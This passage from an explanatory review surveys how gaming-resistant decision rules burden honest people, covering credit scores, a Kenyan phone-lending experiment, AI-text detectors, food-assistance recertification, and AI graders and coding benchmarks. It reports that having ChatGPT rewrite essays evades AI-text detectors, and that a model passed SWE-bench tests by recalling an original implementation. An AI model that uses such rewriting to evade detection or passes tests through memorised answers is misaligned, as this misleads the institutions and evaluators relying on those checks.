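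The study did not follow anyone who was trying to raise a score, and it did not measure what trying would cost. It therefore tests the model's assumptions about scores and repayment, which hold up well in this sample, but not how borrowers behave. The widening gap follows arithmetically from the two score distributions and a linear cost. Milli and colleagues call the cost model coarse. The model also starts from features that nobody has altered yet, whereas the scores may already include some past gaming, since borrowers open accounts to improve them.

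More recent and much larger data support the assumption about scores. Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Access in the United States*, linked credit bureau records to Census data for the American population. They found large differences in scores by race and class that emerge by age 25 and persist throughout life. Black people and people from low-income families get lower scores than others with the same future repayment behaviour, so by this comparison their scores are too low. But they also fall behind on payments more often than others with the same score, so by that comparison their scores are too high.

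A group can bear a much higher burden even when a score is equally accurate for everyone. In the worked example where B has weaker features, six in ten agents with a likelihood of 0.6 deserve to pass in both groups. But deserving agents have an average likelihood of 0.67 in A and 0.5 in B, because low likelihoods are more common throughout B. Recalibrating American credit scores so that each score meant the same risk for every group would lower Black borrowers' scores and so increase the burden on those who repay. Bakker and colleagues attribute the differences in scores mainly to differences in missed payments that begin in young adulthood, which no choice of threshold can undo.

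### Two groups, one threshold

Hu and colleagues ask which group suffers from the institution's mistakes. In the simplest version of their model, each candidate has a true score between 0 and 1 and belongs to group A or B. Raising a score by a given amount costs a member of B at least as much as a member of A. The cost can include time and access to information as well as money, and the same fee counts as a higher cost for a poorer candidate if it hurts them more. The institution knows both groups' costs and the score each group needs to deserve a pass. But it has to publish a single threshold for everyone, because institutions can rarely apply different rules to different groups, especially when the law protects group membership.

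Suppose that anyone in either group with a true score of 0.5 or more deserves to pass, and that passing is worth 1. Members of A are willing to raise their scores by up to 0.2 to pass, and members of B by up to 0.1. The institution would make no mistakes with a threshold of 0.7 if it dealt only with A, or with a threshold of 0.6 if it dealt only with B, but no single threshold avoids mistakes for both groups.

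| Threshold | Undeserving A who pass | Undeserving B who pass | Deserving A who fail | Deserving B who fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.5 | none | none |
| 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.5 | none | none | none |
| 0.65 | 0.45 to 0.5 | none | none | 0.5 to 0.55 |
| 0.7 | none | none | none | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| 0.8 | none | none | 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.5 to 0.7 |

Lowering the threshold below 0.6 admits more undeserving candidates and no more deserving ones, because every deserving candidate already passes at 0.6. Raising it above 0.7 rejects more deserving candidates and no more undeserving ones. An institution that dislikes both kinds of mistake will therefore choose a threshold from 0.6 to 0.7, however it weighs them. Hu and colleagues call these thresholds undominated, since no alternative is better under every choice of penalties. At each of them, any errors in A are false positives and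 any errors in B are false negatives.

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 turns away more undeserving candidates, and every deserving one still passes, although some have to spend more. From 0.6 onwards, each further increase excludes some undeserving members of A but also some deserving members of B. The spending needed to pass also differs between the groups. At a threshold of 0.7, a candidate with a true score of 0.65 spends 0.25 if in A and 0.5 if in B, assuming spending per point is constant within each group.

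Which end of the range the institution chooses depends on how heavily it penalizes each kind of error. If scores are spread evenly and the groups are equal in size, each step from 0.6 to 0.7 replaces false positives with an equal number of false negatives, so an institution that considers both equally bad has no preference. A lender that loses more on a default than it gains on a good loan will choose 0.7, and all its mistakes will be rejections of deserving members of B. Hu and colleagues show that when penalties are equal and the groups' costs are proportional, the institution prefers the strict end if each extra point costs more than the last, and the lenient end if each costs less.

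The result also holds when there are several features and costs are linear. Candidates then change whichever feature raises their score most per unit of cost, and the two groups may choose different features. Hu and colleagues prove that a perfect rule still exists for each group alone. Suppose the institution uses some other rule that wrongly rejects deserving members of A. It could also accept anyone who meets the rule that is perfect for A. This would admit the rejected members without letting in any more undeserving candidates from A, because the added rule makes no mistakes there, or from B, because changes cost B at least as much. The original rule's mistakes were therefore avoidable. A symmetric argument rules out false positives in B.

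A split this clean requires strong assumptions. In this model, the true features determine exactly who deserves to pass, whereas in the model of Milli and colleagues they only affect how likely someone is to deserve it. If the features leave any doubt, both groups will include deserving agents who fail and undeserving ones who pass. The split also requires everyone to respond perfectly, since deserving members of A who refuse to inflate their scores can fail too. The result shows how unequal costs push the two groups toward different errors, but it doesn't predict that a real institution will wrongly reject members of only one group.

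### When a subsidy raises the threshold

If higher costs are the problem, the institution could pay part of them. Hu and colleagues study a subsidy that covers a fixed share of what members of B spend on raising their scores. The institution chooses the share and the threshold together to minimise its mistakes plus a charge for the money it pays out. They find that the subsidy can leave candidates in both groups worse off.

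In Hu and colleagues' main example, groups A and B are equal in size and true scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Candidates in A deserve to pass if their true score is at least 0.4, and candidates in B if theirs is at least 0.3. The model allows different thresholds because disadvantage can lower a group's scores before any gaming takes place. Raising a score from *x* to *y* costs *c*(*y*) − *c*(*x*), where *c*(*x*) is 8√*x* + *x* for A and 12√*x* for B.

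Without a subsidy, the institution sets a threshold of 0.398. This classifies every member of B correctly, but it also admits undeserving members of A with true scores from 0.272 to 0.4. With a subsidy, the institution pays about 44% of B's costs and raises the threshold to 0.546, which classifies every member of A correctly. But members of B with true scores from 0.30 to 0.348, who deserve to pass and would pass without the subsidy, now fail.

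The subsidy doesn't make up for the higher threshold, even for those in B who still pass. A candidate with a true score of 0.35 used to spend 0.47 to reach 0.398 and now spends 0.99, after the subsidy, to reach 0.546. A candidate at 0.4 used to pass without spending anything and now spends 0.71. Members of A also face the higher threshold but get no subsidy, and the undeserving ones lose their places. No candidate in either group gains, but the institution does, because its mistakes fall from about 6.4% of all candidates to 2.4%, which it values more than the money it spends.

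Hu and colleagues prove that subsidies can have this effect, not that they usually do, and they say explicitly that the harm does not always arise. Its size also varies. In another of their examples, where costs are linear and the institution penalises a false negative twice as heavily as a false positive, the institution subsidises only 0.6% of B's costs and raises the threshold from 0.55 to about 0.552. Every deserving member of B still passes, at a very slightly higher cost.

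Their remedy is for the institution to keep classifying agents in the same way when it offers the subsidy. If it held the threshold at 0.398 in the main example and paid the same share, the candidate at 0.35 would spend 0.26 instead of 0.47. Holding the threshold fixed protects deserving members of B, but the subsidy would also let undeserving members of B with true scores from about 0.232 reach it, on top of the undeserving members of A who already do. An institution concerned only with its own errors and spending would prefer to raise the threshold, so the remedy needs either a commitment from the institution or someone to enforce it.

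Hu and colleagues also give an example in which both groups would on average be better off, and the institution more accurate, if nobody could game. The effort of gaming rises linearly with the score increase, and the institution sets its threshold so that it makes the same number of mistakes in each group. With gaming and no subsidy, the threshold is 0.64, and deserving members of B with true scores from 0.3 to 0.39 fail. Without gaming, the threshold is 0.35, and only those with scores from 0.3 to 0.35 fail. Some undeserving members of A lose their places when gaming is impossible, but A as a whole saves more in effort than it loses.

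### Near-identical agents

A threshold can also separate two people in the same group who hardly differ. In *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification*, Zuo and Khalili (2026) express the principle that similar people should get similar treatment as a limit on how fast costs and outcomes may change with people's features. They prove that under mild conditions no fixed threshold can satisfy this limit.

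The problem occurs at the lowest score from which gaming is worthwhile. With a threshold of 0.7, a benefit of 1 and a cost of 5 per unit, an agent at 0.500 spends 1.00 and passes. An agent at 0.499 would have to spend 1.005, more than passing is worth, so it spends nothing and fails. Because spending jumps from zero to the full value of passing between agents whose scores can be arbitrarily close, no limit on its rate of change can hold.

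The jump is less unfair than it sounds because the agent who incurs the higher cost also passes. After subtracting the cost, neither the agent at 0.500 nor the agent at 0.499 gains anything from passing. Social burden counts their minimum costs of passing, which are also almost the same. The jump matters most when the decision has effects the agent doesn't account for, or when incurring a large cost is itself harmful.

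Zuo and Khalili propose drawing the threshold at random and capping how much probability can fall on any narrow range of thresholds. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.65 to 0.75, the agent at 0.500 has a 50% chance of passing and the agent at 0.499 has a 49% chance. Their average costs are 0.44 and 0.43. In the running example, this lottery would spread the burden more smoothly but leave social burden at about 0.57, and it would reduce accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

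The guarantee applies only on average over the draws. Once the institution has drawn a threshold of 0.7, the two agents get the same unequal results as before. The calculation also assumes that agents know the drawn threshold before they decide how much to spend. The proof doesn't cover the case where they must spend first and gamble on the draw. *Beyond Independent Manipulation* (2026) raises the separate concern that agents who expect similar people to be treated alike may imitate accepted people near them, so one agent's gaming comes to depend on who else has passed.

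Zuo and Khalili use linear programming, a standard and usually fast optimisation method, to find the most accurate distribution of thresholds under a given cap. They tested it on 5,000 simulated borrowers drawn from real American credit score distributions, and on the records of 18,692 law students to predict who would pass the bar exam. As in the earlier credit study, they assumed the costs of gaming rather than observing how people responded. They measured unfairness by the largest difference in average cost between any two people relative to the difference in their features, and accuracy by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls with both kinds of mistake.

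On the credit data, the unfairness measure fell from 3.4 to 0.9 with no loss of accuracy. The tightest cap reduced it to 0.09 but lowered F1 from 0.986 to 0.975. The trade-off was much worse on the law school data, where even the loosest cap lowered F1 from 0.680 to 0.587, although the unfairness measure fell from 3.8 to 0.27.

Random thresholds did little to reduce the difference between groups. On the credit data, the acceptance rates of Black and white borrowers differed by about 35 percentage points under the fixed threshold and every version of the lottery. Zuo and Khalili reduced the difference to 5 points by drawing thresholds from a separate distribution for each race, but F1 dropped to 0.756. That approach also requires the institution to treat applicants differently by race, which the single-threshold model of Hu and colleagues rules out.

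## Has the burden been observed among real people?

Both studies of American credit scores had to assume how hard it is for a borrower to raise a score. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, measured this kind of difficulty by paying 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi to game a series of rules. They know of no earlier study that put this kind of gaming-resistant rule into use and tested it on people with a reason to game it. The experiment is good evidence that making a rule harder to game can make it more accurate. It contains much less evidence about the burden on honest agents, and AI-text detectors and American food assistance are better places to look for that.

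### Paying people to game a phone app

Phone-based lenders in Kenya decide how much to lend based on how an applicant uses a phone. Around the time of the experiment, 27% of Kenyan adults had a loan of this kind outstanding. Borrowers learn which habits raise their credit limit. Björkegren and colleagues cite a swindler who used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's formula and then took $30,000 in a day.

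Regulations kept the researchers from making real loans, so their app predicted other things about its users, such as income or performance on a reasoning test, and paid them according to the prediction. It recorded more than 1,000 features of phone use, including calls, texts and battery level.

The researchers assigned weekly challenges at random. In some weeks participants received a flat payment whatever they did, which showed how they normally used their phones. In others the app paid for a single behaviour, for example 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. The researchers varied the behaviour and the rate to measure how much people changed what they did for a given reward. An extra cent per action increased the number of texts by about 24.5 a week, but increased the number of people called during working hours by only 0.5. The individual estimates are imprecise,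 but together they leave little doubt that people responded.

To turn these responses into costs, Björkegren and colleagues assume that the cost of changing a behaviour grows with the square of the change. If someone normally makes *x*<sub>0</sub> calls and the app pays *β* for each one, the best response is

*x* = *x*<sub>0</sub> + *γβ*/*c*

where *c* measures how hard the behaviour is to change and *γ* is the person's gaming ability. They put *c* at 0.035 for texts sent and 0.48 for calls made. A reward of 0.4 cents would therefore move a person with an ability of 1 by about 11 texts, but by less than one call.

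People varied a good deal in how easily they could change their behaviour. Someone at the 90th percentile could do so twice as easily as someone at the 10th, and so would change it twice as much for the same reward and make twice the profit. Much of this variation is unexplained. People who described their technical skills as advanced found gaming only about 9% easier. Hu and colleagues' model depends on gaming being harder for some groups than others. The experiment confirms that how hard gaming is differs between people, but the difference between these skill groups is small.

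### A more accurate rule

The standard rule used the weights that best predicted a characteristic from ordinary phone use. The gaming-resistant rule used the weights that ought to predict best after everyone has responded. With a single feature, it chooses *α* and *β* to minimise

E[(*y* − *α* − *β*(*x*<sub>0</sub> + *γβ*/*c*))²]

where *y* is the payment the person should get. If everyone had the same *γ*, gaming would add the same amount to every score, and the institution could subtract it by lowering *α*. The trouble comes from differences in ability, because a high score may then belong to a well-qualified person or just to a good gamer. So the resistant rule tends to put less weight on features that are easy to change. To predict income, the standard rule deducted 0.395 cents for each text sent and the resistant rule only 0.107 cents. The reward for an outgoing call, which is harder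 to fake, fell much less, from 0.625 to 0.542 cents.

In the last part of the experiment, the researchers randomly assigned participants to one rule or the other and offered them up to 1,000 shillings if the app classified them as, say, high earners. Some participants learned only the target. Others also saw the formula in plain words and could use sliders to work out what any change would earn (Björkegren and colleagues, 2026, online appendix). The table gives the typical error across all targets, measured as how far the app's payment was from what it should have been given the person's true characteristics.

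| | Standard rule | Gaming-resistant rule |
|---|---|---|
| No reward for gaming | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Reward, formula secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Reward, formula revealed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

The resistant rule was slightly worse when nobody had a reason to game, and 11% better when people knew the formula (*p* = 0.021). Revealing the standard formula raised the error by 23%, but an institution that switched to the resistant rule at the same time would have seen it rise by only 9.3%. For the income target alone, the errors were $3.68 and $3.48, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.495).

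Neither rule predicted income well. Phone use explained less than 3% of the variation in income, and the typical error was larger than the average payment. Participants' gaming also did less damage than expected. The model predicted an error of $7.78 for the standard rule once participants knew the formula, but the actual error was $4.64. This fits the warning from Jagadeesan and colleagues that an institution that assumes perfect gaming will harden its rule too much.

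### What participants spent

All these figures average the rule's accuracy over all participants, so they do not show whether those who deserved a high payment did better or worse under the resistant rule. Payments rose smoothly with the prediction, so there was no threshold for a deserving participant to miss. A strict rule could not deter anyone from taking part, because participants agreed to take part each week before the app showed them their challenge. The random assignment establishes that changing the rule caused the gain in accuracy, but the experiment did not directly measure any of the three burdens on honest agents.

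The cost estimates do allow a rough calculation of effort. A person with an ability of 1 who responds perfectly puts effort worth *β*²/2*c* into each feature. For the income target, this comes to about 2.7 cents a week under the standard rule and 0.6 cents under the resistant one. By this reckoning, hardening reduced the effort people put into gaming, whereas a higher threshold increases the effort deserving agents need to make. The results differ because the app had no pass mark. When each text counts for less, participants change their texting less and accept a smaller adjustment to the payment, but an applicant who has to reach a fixed score must make up the missing points elsewhere.

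As in the admissions example, people can waste effort even when a rule is accurate. In an earlier version of the study, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), Björkegren and colleagues simulate this for a population in which everyone games equally well. They remark that the result might satisfy a firm but perhaps not a social planner. They also show how an institution could include the burden of gaming in its objective, though the rules they tested in Kenya did not include it.

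Participants who had to guess the formula could also waste effort by changing their behaviour in the wrong direction. When they knew only the target, 61% of the estimated changes in behaviour went against what the formula rewarded, compared with 26% when they could see the formula. Many of these changes are too small to distinguish from chance. Still, an honest agent who has to guess at a secret rule may spend effort and end up looking worse.

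### When gaming makes a rule better

Björkegren and colleagues also point out that gaming can improve a rule when the people an institution wants to select find gaming easier than others do, because it then helps to identify them. For example, an employer looking for people who are good with computers might learn something from an applicant's ability to game an online test. The idea goes back to the economist Michael Spence, who argued in 1973 that a signal that takes effort can be informative when the right people can send it more easily. In such cases, the best rule may put more weight on a feature that is easy to change.

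The support for this is a simulation in the 2020 version, where the effect is tiny. Gaming lowered the standard rule's squared error from 8.724 to 8.720, and the resistant rule's from 8.725 to 8.719. In the field experiment, the method could detect such a pattern only through self-reported technical skill, which made little difference to gaming ability. The argument also reverses when an institution is looking for people who find gaming hard, as an aid programme for the poor may well be. Even where the argument holds, the added accuracy comes from effort that deserving people have to make.

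### Honest writers and AI-text detectors

An AI-text detector estimates whether a person or a language model wrote a text. When used on student essays, it checks for one kind of gaming, but it can fail students who wrote every word themselves. Research on detectors calls this error a false positive because the detector tests for AI text. In the terms used here, it is a false negative because someone who should pass fails. This section uses "false flag" in place of both terms.

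Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, ran seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The detectors correctly classified nearly all the American essays as human-written. According to Liang (2025), whose thesis gives the exact figures, they falsely flagged an average of 61% of the TOEFL essays as AI-written. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 18 were flagged by all seven detectors and 89 by at least one.

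The likely explanation is perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. AI text tends to be easy to predict, and so does the prose of someone with a limited vocabulary. The 18 essays that every detector flagged had significantly lower perplexity than the other TOEFL essays.

The two sets of essays differed in the writers' ages and the tasks as well as the writers' first language. But Liang and colleagues also had ChatGPT change the word choices in the TOEFL essays to sound more like a native speaker's, and false flags fell significantly. If the detectors had been responding to AI involvement, flags should have risen, because ChatGPT had now edited every essay. The drop is therefore good evidence that word choice was responsible. Flags rose when ChatGPT simplified the American essays, but that is weaker evidence, because the detectors may have picked up real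 traces of ChatGPT.

An honest student could therefore avoid suspicion by having an AI model rewrite their own work. That student would be in the same position as the university applicant at 0.6. Liang and colleagues showed that such rewriting works, but they made the changes themselves, so their study measures false flags and not how many students have their work rewritten. Dishonest students could avoid detection just as easily. When Liang and colleagues told ChatGPT to rewrite its own college admission essays in more literary language, detection rates dropped from as high as 100% to at most 13%.

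The detectors in that study are several generations old, and the best recent ones do far better. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), Jabarian and Imas compared three commercial detectors with an open-source one. According to Chicago Booth, they used about 2,000 human passages from blogs, consumer reviews, news articles, novels, restaurant reviews and résumés, along with AI versions from four language models. The commercial detector Pangram made almost no errors. The open-source detector falsely flagged up to 78% of human text, according to BFI's 2025 research brief of the same title.

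So the burden on honest writers depends heavily on which detector an institution uses. But none of the six kinds of text is a student essay, and Pangram's low error rate on news articles and novels may not carry over to essays by people still learning English. *False Positive Risk in AI Detection of L2 Academic Writing*, an exploratory case study from July 2026, assumes that academic prose in a second language has recurring features that make it predictable. It investigates why detectors might flag such prose, not how often they do.

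### Choosing how suspicious to be

Detectors have a threshold too, and an institution that lowers it catches more AI writing but also flags more honest writers. Jabarian and Imas first evaluated each detector at the threshold that maximises the share of AI text it catches minus the share of human text it flags. This treats missing one percent of AI text as equally bad as flagging one percent of human text. Suppose a detector can either catch 95% of AI text and flag 8% of human text, or catch 85% and flag 0.5%. The first setting scores higher, at 87 against 84.5, although it flags sixteen times as many honest writers.

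Jabarian and Imas then let the institution set a cap on false flags and asked which detectors could still work under it. They found that only Pangram could meet a cap of 0.5% without losing accuracy. This part of the study is the most useful for identifying cause, because the texts and the detector stay the same while only the threshold changes, so any additional false flags result from the stricter setting.

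Even a 0.5% rate means five false flags in every thousand honest texts. If errors were independent, a student who handed in 20 essays would have about a 10% chance of at least one false flag. Errors probably aren't independent, because people tend to keep the same style from one essay to the next. In that case, fewer students would ever get a false flag, but those who did would get several.

A false flag also need not lead to an accusation, since a teacher may ignore it or ask to see drafts. The definition of a flag varies too. Pangram and GPTZero, two of the three detectors in a comparison by Epoch AI, sometimes return a "Mixed" verdict, which classifies a document as part human and part AI. Epoch AI does not count this verdict as catching an AI text. A school that opened an inquiry after every "Mixed" verdict would be stricter, and could burden honest students whom a count of "AI" verdicts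 would leave out.

### Eligible people who lose food assistance

Repeated eligibility checks in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the largest food assistance programme in the United States, provide stronger evidence of harm to particular people. Recipients have to show, usually every six to twelve months, that they still qualify. *Program Recertification Costs* explains that they must send in proof of income and complete an interview with a caseworker before a deadline. An earlier summary of the same research, by Homonoff and Somerville (2018), reports that about half succeed. A large share of those who fail successfully reapply within the following months, so many of them had probably been eligible all along.

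That pattern alone proves little, because a household's income can rise above the limit and fall again. Homonoff and Somerville (2021) had a better test because the programme set first interview dates at random. Recipients with a late date had less time to reschedule if they missed the interview. The date has no bearing on whether a household qualifies, so if only ineligible households failed the check, those with early and late dates would fail at the same rate.

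Late interview dates reduced successful recertification by 22%. If half of households would otherwise have succeeded, 11 more in every hundred lost their benefits. Most of the households that failed came back quickly, but a quarter were still out of the programme more than a year later. The working paper by Homonoff and Somerville puts the average loss over the following year at $600. *SNAP Experiences Summary* (2025), citing the published article, puts it at $550.

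This study directly measures qualified people failing a check and what that cost them, and because the dates were random, the lack of time was clearly the cause. It does not measure the burden of the whole check, because every household in the comparison had to recertify. The late dates also made the check harder by accident, not to stop fraud, so the study shows how a harder check affects eligible people but not what an institution gains from it. Unrath writes that policymakers cannot avoid some verification in a programme for people on low incomes, but that reporting requirements drive many participants out, while less frequent reporting might let ineligible households stay on.

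Homonoff and Somerville found that households that lost benefits because of a late interview were as needy as the average participant, so the extra difficulty did not direct help to those who needed it most. This counts against defending a burdensome check on the grounds that people who really need help will make the effort. The same reasoning explains how gaming can improve a rule, except that here the effort of doing paperwork is supposed to signal need.

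*SNAP Experiences Summary* reports that younger adults, people with jobs and households with children are more likely to drop out of SNAP and return, and that many older people also have trouble with recertification. These differences do not show the causes. FRAC, an anti-hunger advocacy group, expects a recent federal law, H.R. 1, to make matters worse for older adults who cannot prove that a disability, for example, exempts them from its requirements. FRAC made this forecast without a comparison like the one the random dates provided.

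Homonoff, in an article from the American Economic Association, suggests continuing benefits for an extra month or giving everyone thirty days after the assigned interview to finish the paperwork. Either change would remove much of the disadvantage of a late interview date without changing the income limits.

Recertification records do not include people who never applied because the paperwork put them off. The closest cases are the households that stayed away for more than a year. Some of them may have given up on a programme they still qualified for, while others may no longer have needed it.

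## Do AI graders reject correct but unconventional outputs?

AI graders do reject correct outputs, often because an answer comes in an unexpected form or a solution uses a method the grader's designers did not think of. How often this happens is harder to establish. Researchers usually look for false negatives by re-marking outputs that a grader has failed, so the best-known percentages are shares of recorded failures. The share of all correct outputs that a grader rejects can be several times smaller.

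### How graders work

Many graders are programs that find the final answer in an output, convert it to a standard form and compare it with a stored reference answer. An error at any of these steps can make the grader reject a correct answer. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) gives an example from CORE-Bench, a set of tasks that tests whether AI systems can reproduce the results of published research. The grader expected 96.124991… and penalised an answer of 96.12.

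Software tests grade a program by running it. SWE-bench, the best-known benchmark of this kind, takes its problems from bugs and feature requests that open-source programmers have already resolved. The AI system gets the original problem description and the code as it was before the fix, and it passes if its own fix satisfies tests it can't see. In one problem, the system has to make a Python tool called pylint show the types of variables in its diagrams. The original programmer put part of the solution in a new function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by name, but that name isn't in the problem description. If a system solves the problem with a function called something else, the tests crash before they check its code.

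An AI judge is a language model that compares an output with a reference answer or a rubric (a list of criteria). It can recognise that "one half" and "0.5" are the same answer, but a fault in the reference or rubric can still mislead it. One criterion in a sample rubric from Anthropic's guide requires an AI agent that handles refunds to base its reply on the results of a particular tool that looks up the company's policy. An agent that already had the policy and applied it correctly without using the tool would fail that criterion. Anthropic recommends calibrating AI judges against human experts and letting them answer "Unknown" when they lack information.

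### Correct answers in the wrong form

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used to run a leaderboard of openly available language models. Its mathematics test had 1,324 hard problems. After seeing five worked examples, a model had to write "Final answer is" before its result and end with "I hope it is correct." Many models solved the problem but worded the ending differently, so the grader found no answer. It also marked "k = 1" wrong when the reference answer was "1", and it could not handle many intervals, sets and matrices.

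In February 2025 Hugging Face switched to a more flexible grader called Math-Verify and re-marked all 3,751 models ever submitted. According to its *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025), the average model was credited with solving 61 more problems, a gain of 4.66 percentage points. But scores for Qwen models more than doubled, and scores for DeepSeek models almost tripled, because DeepSeek models typically put the final answer in a box, which the old grader could not read. The top 20 in mathematics changed substantially. In the overall ranking across all subjects, the first four places stayed the same, but many models rose by 200 places or more.

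Whether these rejections are false negatives depends on what the institution wants to measure. A user, SandInTheDunes, had earlier reported in *Possibility that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct evaluation was not recorded correctly* that the leaderboard seemed to be counting correct answers as invalid. The maintainers replied that the models were not following the format of the examples. Someone who needs to feed a model's answers into another program may want a test that penalises this. Hugging Face later took the view that the penalty is a problem if the aim is to measure how good a model is at mathematics.

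The rescoring also doesn't show how many of the newly accepted answers were right. For example, Math-Verify treats 0.333333 as equal to 1/3, which a strict examiner might not. The 4.66-point gain is the net effect of changing graders and could include some new false positives.

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) checked whether rejected answers were actually wrong. They had a language model answer each of more than 250,000 mathematics problems four times, then marked the answers against reference answers using Prime Verifier, a widely used program that already accepts some equivalent expressions. It marked about 226,000 correctly formatted answers wrong. Two other language models re-marked these, and the researchers counted an answer as a false negative only if both models judged it correct. About 87,000 of the 226,000 (38.5%) met this condition. The researchers checked 200 of the 87,000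 by hand and disagreed with the two models on only one.

The 38.5% is a share of the answers that Prime Verifier had rejected, although the abstract of *TinyV* describes it as over 38% of model-generated responses. The model produced a million answers, four to each of 250,000 problems, so the 87,000 false negatives are less than 9% of the total. If Prime Verifier accepted few wrong answers and few answers were in the wrong format, about 860,000 answers were correct and the verifier rejected roughly one in ten of them. The true rate could be somewhat higher, because the manual check did not cover correct answers that one of the two language models had missed.

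Most of these answers were ordinary. The most common cause of rejection was the presence of ordinary words in either the answer or the reference. Next came formatting, such as a missing space, and then notation, as when one side writes "*x* > 3" and the other writes the interval "(3, ∞)". What counts as unconventional also varies between graders. DeepSeek models lost many points on Hugging Face's leaderboard for putting their answers in a box, which is the format that Xu and colleagues required.

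Xu and colleagues trained a small language model, also called TinyV, to recheck the answers that Prime Verifier rejects and recover the correct ones. Because TinyV checks only rejected answers, it can remove Prime Verifier's false negatives but not its false positives, and it may add some false positives of its own. They then trained two language models using the verdicts as rewards, once with Prime Verifier alone and once with TinyV added.

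| Benchmark | General model, Prime Verifier alone | General model, TinyV added | Mathematics model, Prime Verifier alone | Mathematics model, TinyV added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.6% | 68.7% | 62.7% | 69.1% |
| MATH | 72.4% | 73.4% | 79.8% | 80.8% |
| AMC | 44.6% | 43.4% | 48.2% | 53.0% |
| Olympiad | 31.7% | 32.4% | 38.0% | 37.0% |

The clearest gains are on HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 problems that Xu and colleagues compiled because their answers are hard to mark. On the other three benchmarks, most of the six changes are about a point, and two are losses. The general model's loss on AMC, a set of American competition problems, is probably a single question, since all the AMC percentages fit a test of 83 questions. Training with TinyV took about 6% more computing resources.

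### Tests that demand one particular solution

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove unfair problems from SWE-bench. Three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. By early 2026, progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from limitations in the models or flaws in the benchmark.

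For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six software engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 82 problems (59.4%). OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores.

OpenAI chose the 138 problems because they were hard to pass, and a faulty test makes a problem hard to pass, so they were not a random sample. The audit shows that at least about 16% of the full 500 problems are flawed. The true share could be higher because nobody audited the other 362, whose tests accept at least one solution that o3 could find but might reject other correct ones. Even the minimum is well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of a 5–10% error rate, given in its *SWE-bench Verified*.

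Not all of the 82 problems penalize unconventional work, either. In 49 of them, about 10% of the full benchmark, the tests accept only a particular implementation, as with `get_annotation`. In another 26, the tests check for something that the description doesn't specify. One of these concerns a function in SymPy, a mathematics library for Python. The original programmer fixed three separate faults at once, and the tests check all three fixes, but the description covers only one. A system that makes only the requested fix fails, however conventional its code is. The other seven problems have miscellaneous flaws.

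When a test demands one implementation, a system that saw the original solution in training can pass, while one that worked out a different valid solution can fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One came from Django, a framework for building websites, and its tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the problem description did not explicitly mention. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added a parameter of that name in about version 4.1.

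OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. To prevent unfair failures, that benchmark adds a list of requirements describing how the original programmers implemented their solution. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit, argues that these requirements frequently go far beyond what a system needs to pass the tests. The list may prevent some unfair failures, but it does so by specifying which solution the system should write.

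The requirements did not prevent all such failures. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, also from 2026, an automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as possibly faulty. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, with a researcher making the final decision, and judged 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In a separate review of the same tasks, with five software engineers assigned to each, the engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

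Some of these broken tasks are too easy to pass because their tests check only part of what the description asks for. The engineers judged this to be the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, while the AI agents that investigated put the figure at 4.1%. In both reviews, roughly a quarter of the benchmark had other faults, namely overly strict tests, missing requirements and misleading descriptions. Of these, only overly strict tests specifically penalise a solution for being unusual.

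The share of faulty tasks also differs from the share of correct solutions that the tests reject, because some correct solutions pass a faulty test. Datacurve, which makes a competing benchmark called DeepSWE, tried to measure rejected solutions directly. It took 30 random tasks from each benchmark, had ten configurations of leading models attempt each task three times, and used an AI judge to decide which attempts had really succeeded. According to ProPakistani's *New Benchmark Ends Competition Among Leading AI Models* (2026), SWE-bench Pro's tests rejected correct solutions 24% of the time and accepted incorrect ones 8.5% of the time. The figures for DeepSWE were 1.1% and 0.3%.

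The 24% needs the same care as the figures from *TinyV*, because it is probably a share of all attempts rather than of correct solutions. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that SWE-bench Pro's tests gave the wrong verdict on roughly a third of all attempts, which is about the sum of the 24% wrongly rejected and the 8.5% wrongly accepted. If the tests had rejected 24% of correct solutions and accepted 8.5% of incorrect ones, the overall error rate would be between those two numbers. If the 24% is a share of all attempts, the tests rejected a larger share of correct solutions, such as 40% if six attempts in ten were correct. The comparison favours Datacurve's own product and relies on an AI judge that will have made mistakes too, so it is weaker evidence than OpenAI's audits, in which engineers examined the tasks.

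*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, reports evidence of the opposite problem, tests that accept inadequate work. Maintainers, who decide which changes go into a software project, reviewed AI-written solutions that had passed the tests. They would have accepted the AI systems' work at a rate about 24 percentage points below the systems' test scores, after adjusting for the maintainers' general strictness, since they accepted only 68% of the original human solutions. METR assumed that the tests never reject a good solution, so its comparison could detect bad solutions that passed but not good solutions that failed. Together with OpenAI's audits, the study suggests that the tests are too strict about some details and too lenient about overall quality.

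### Agents that take another route

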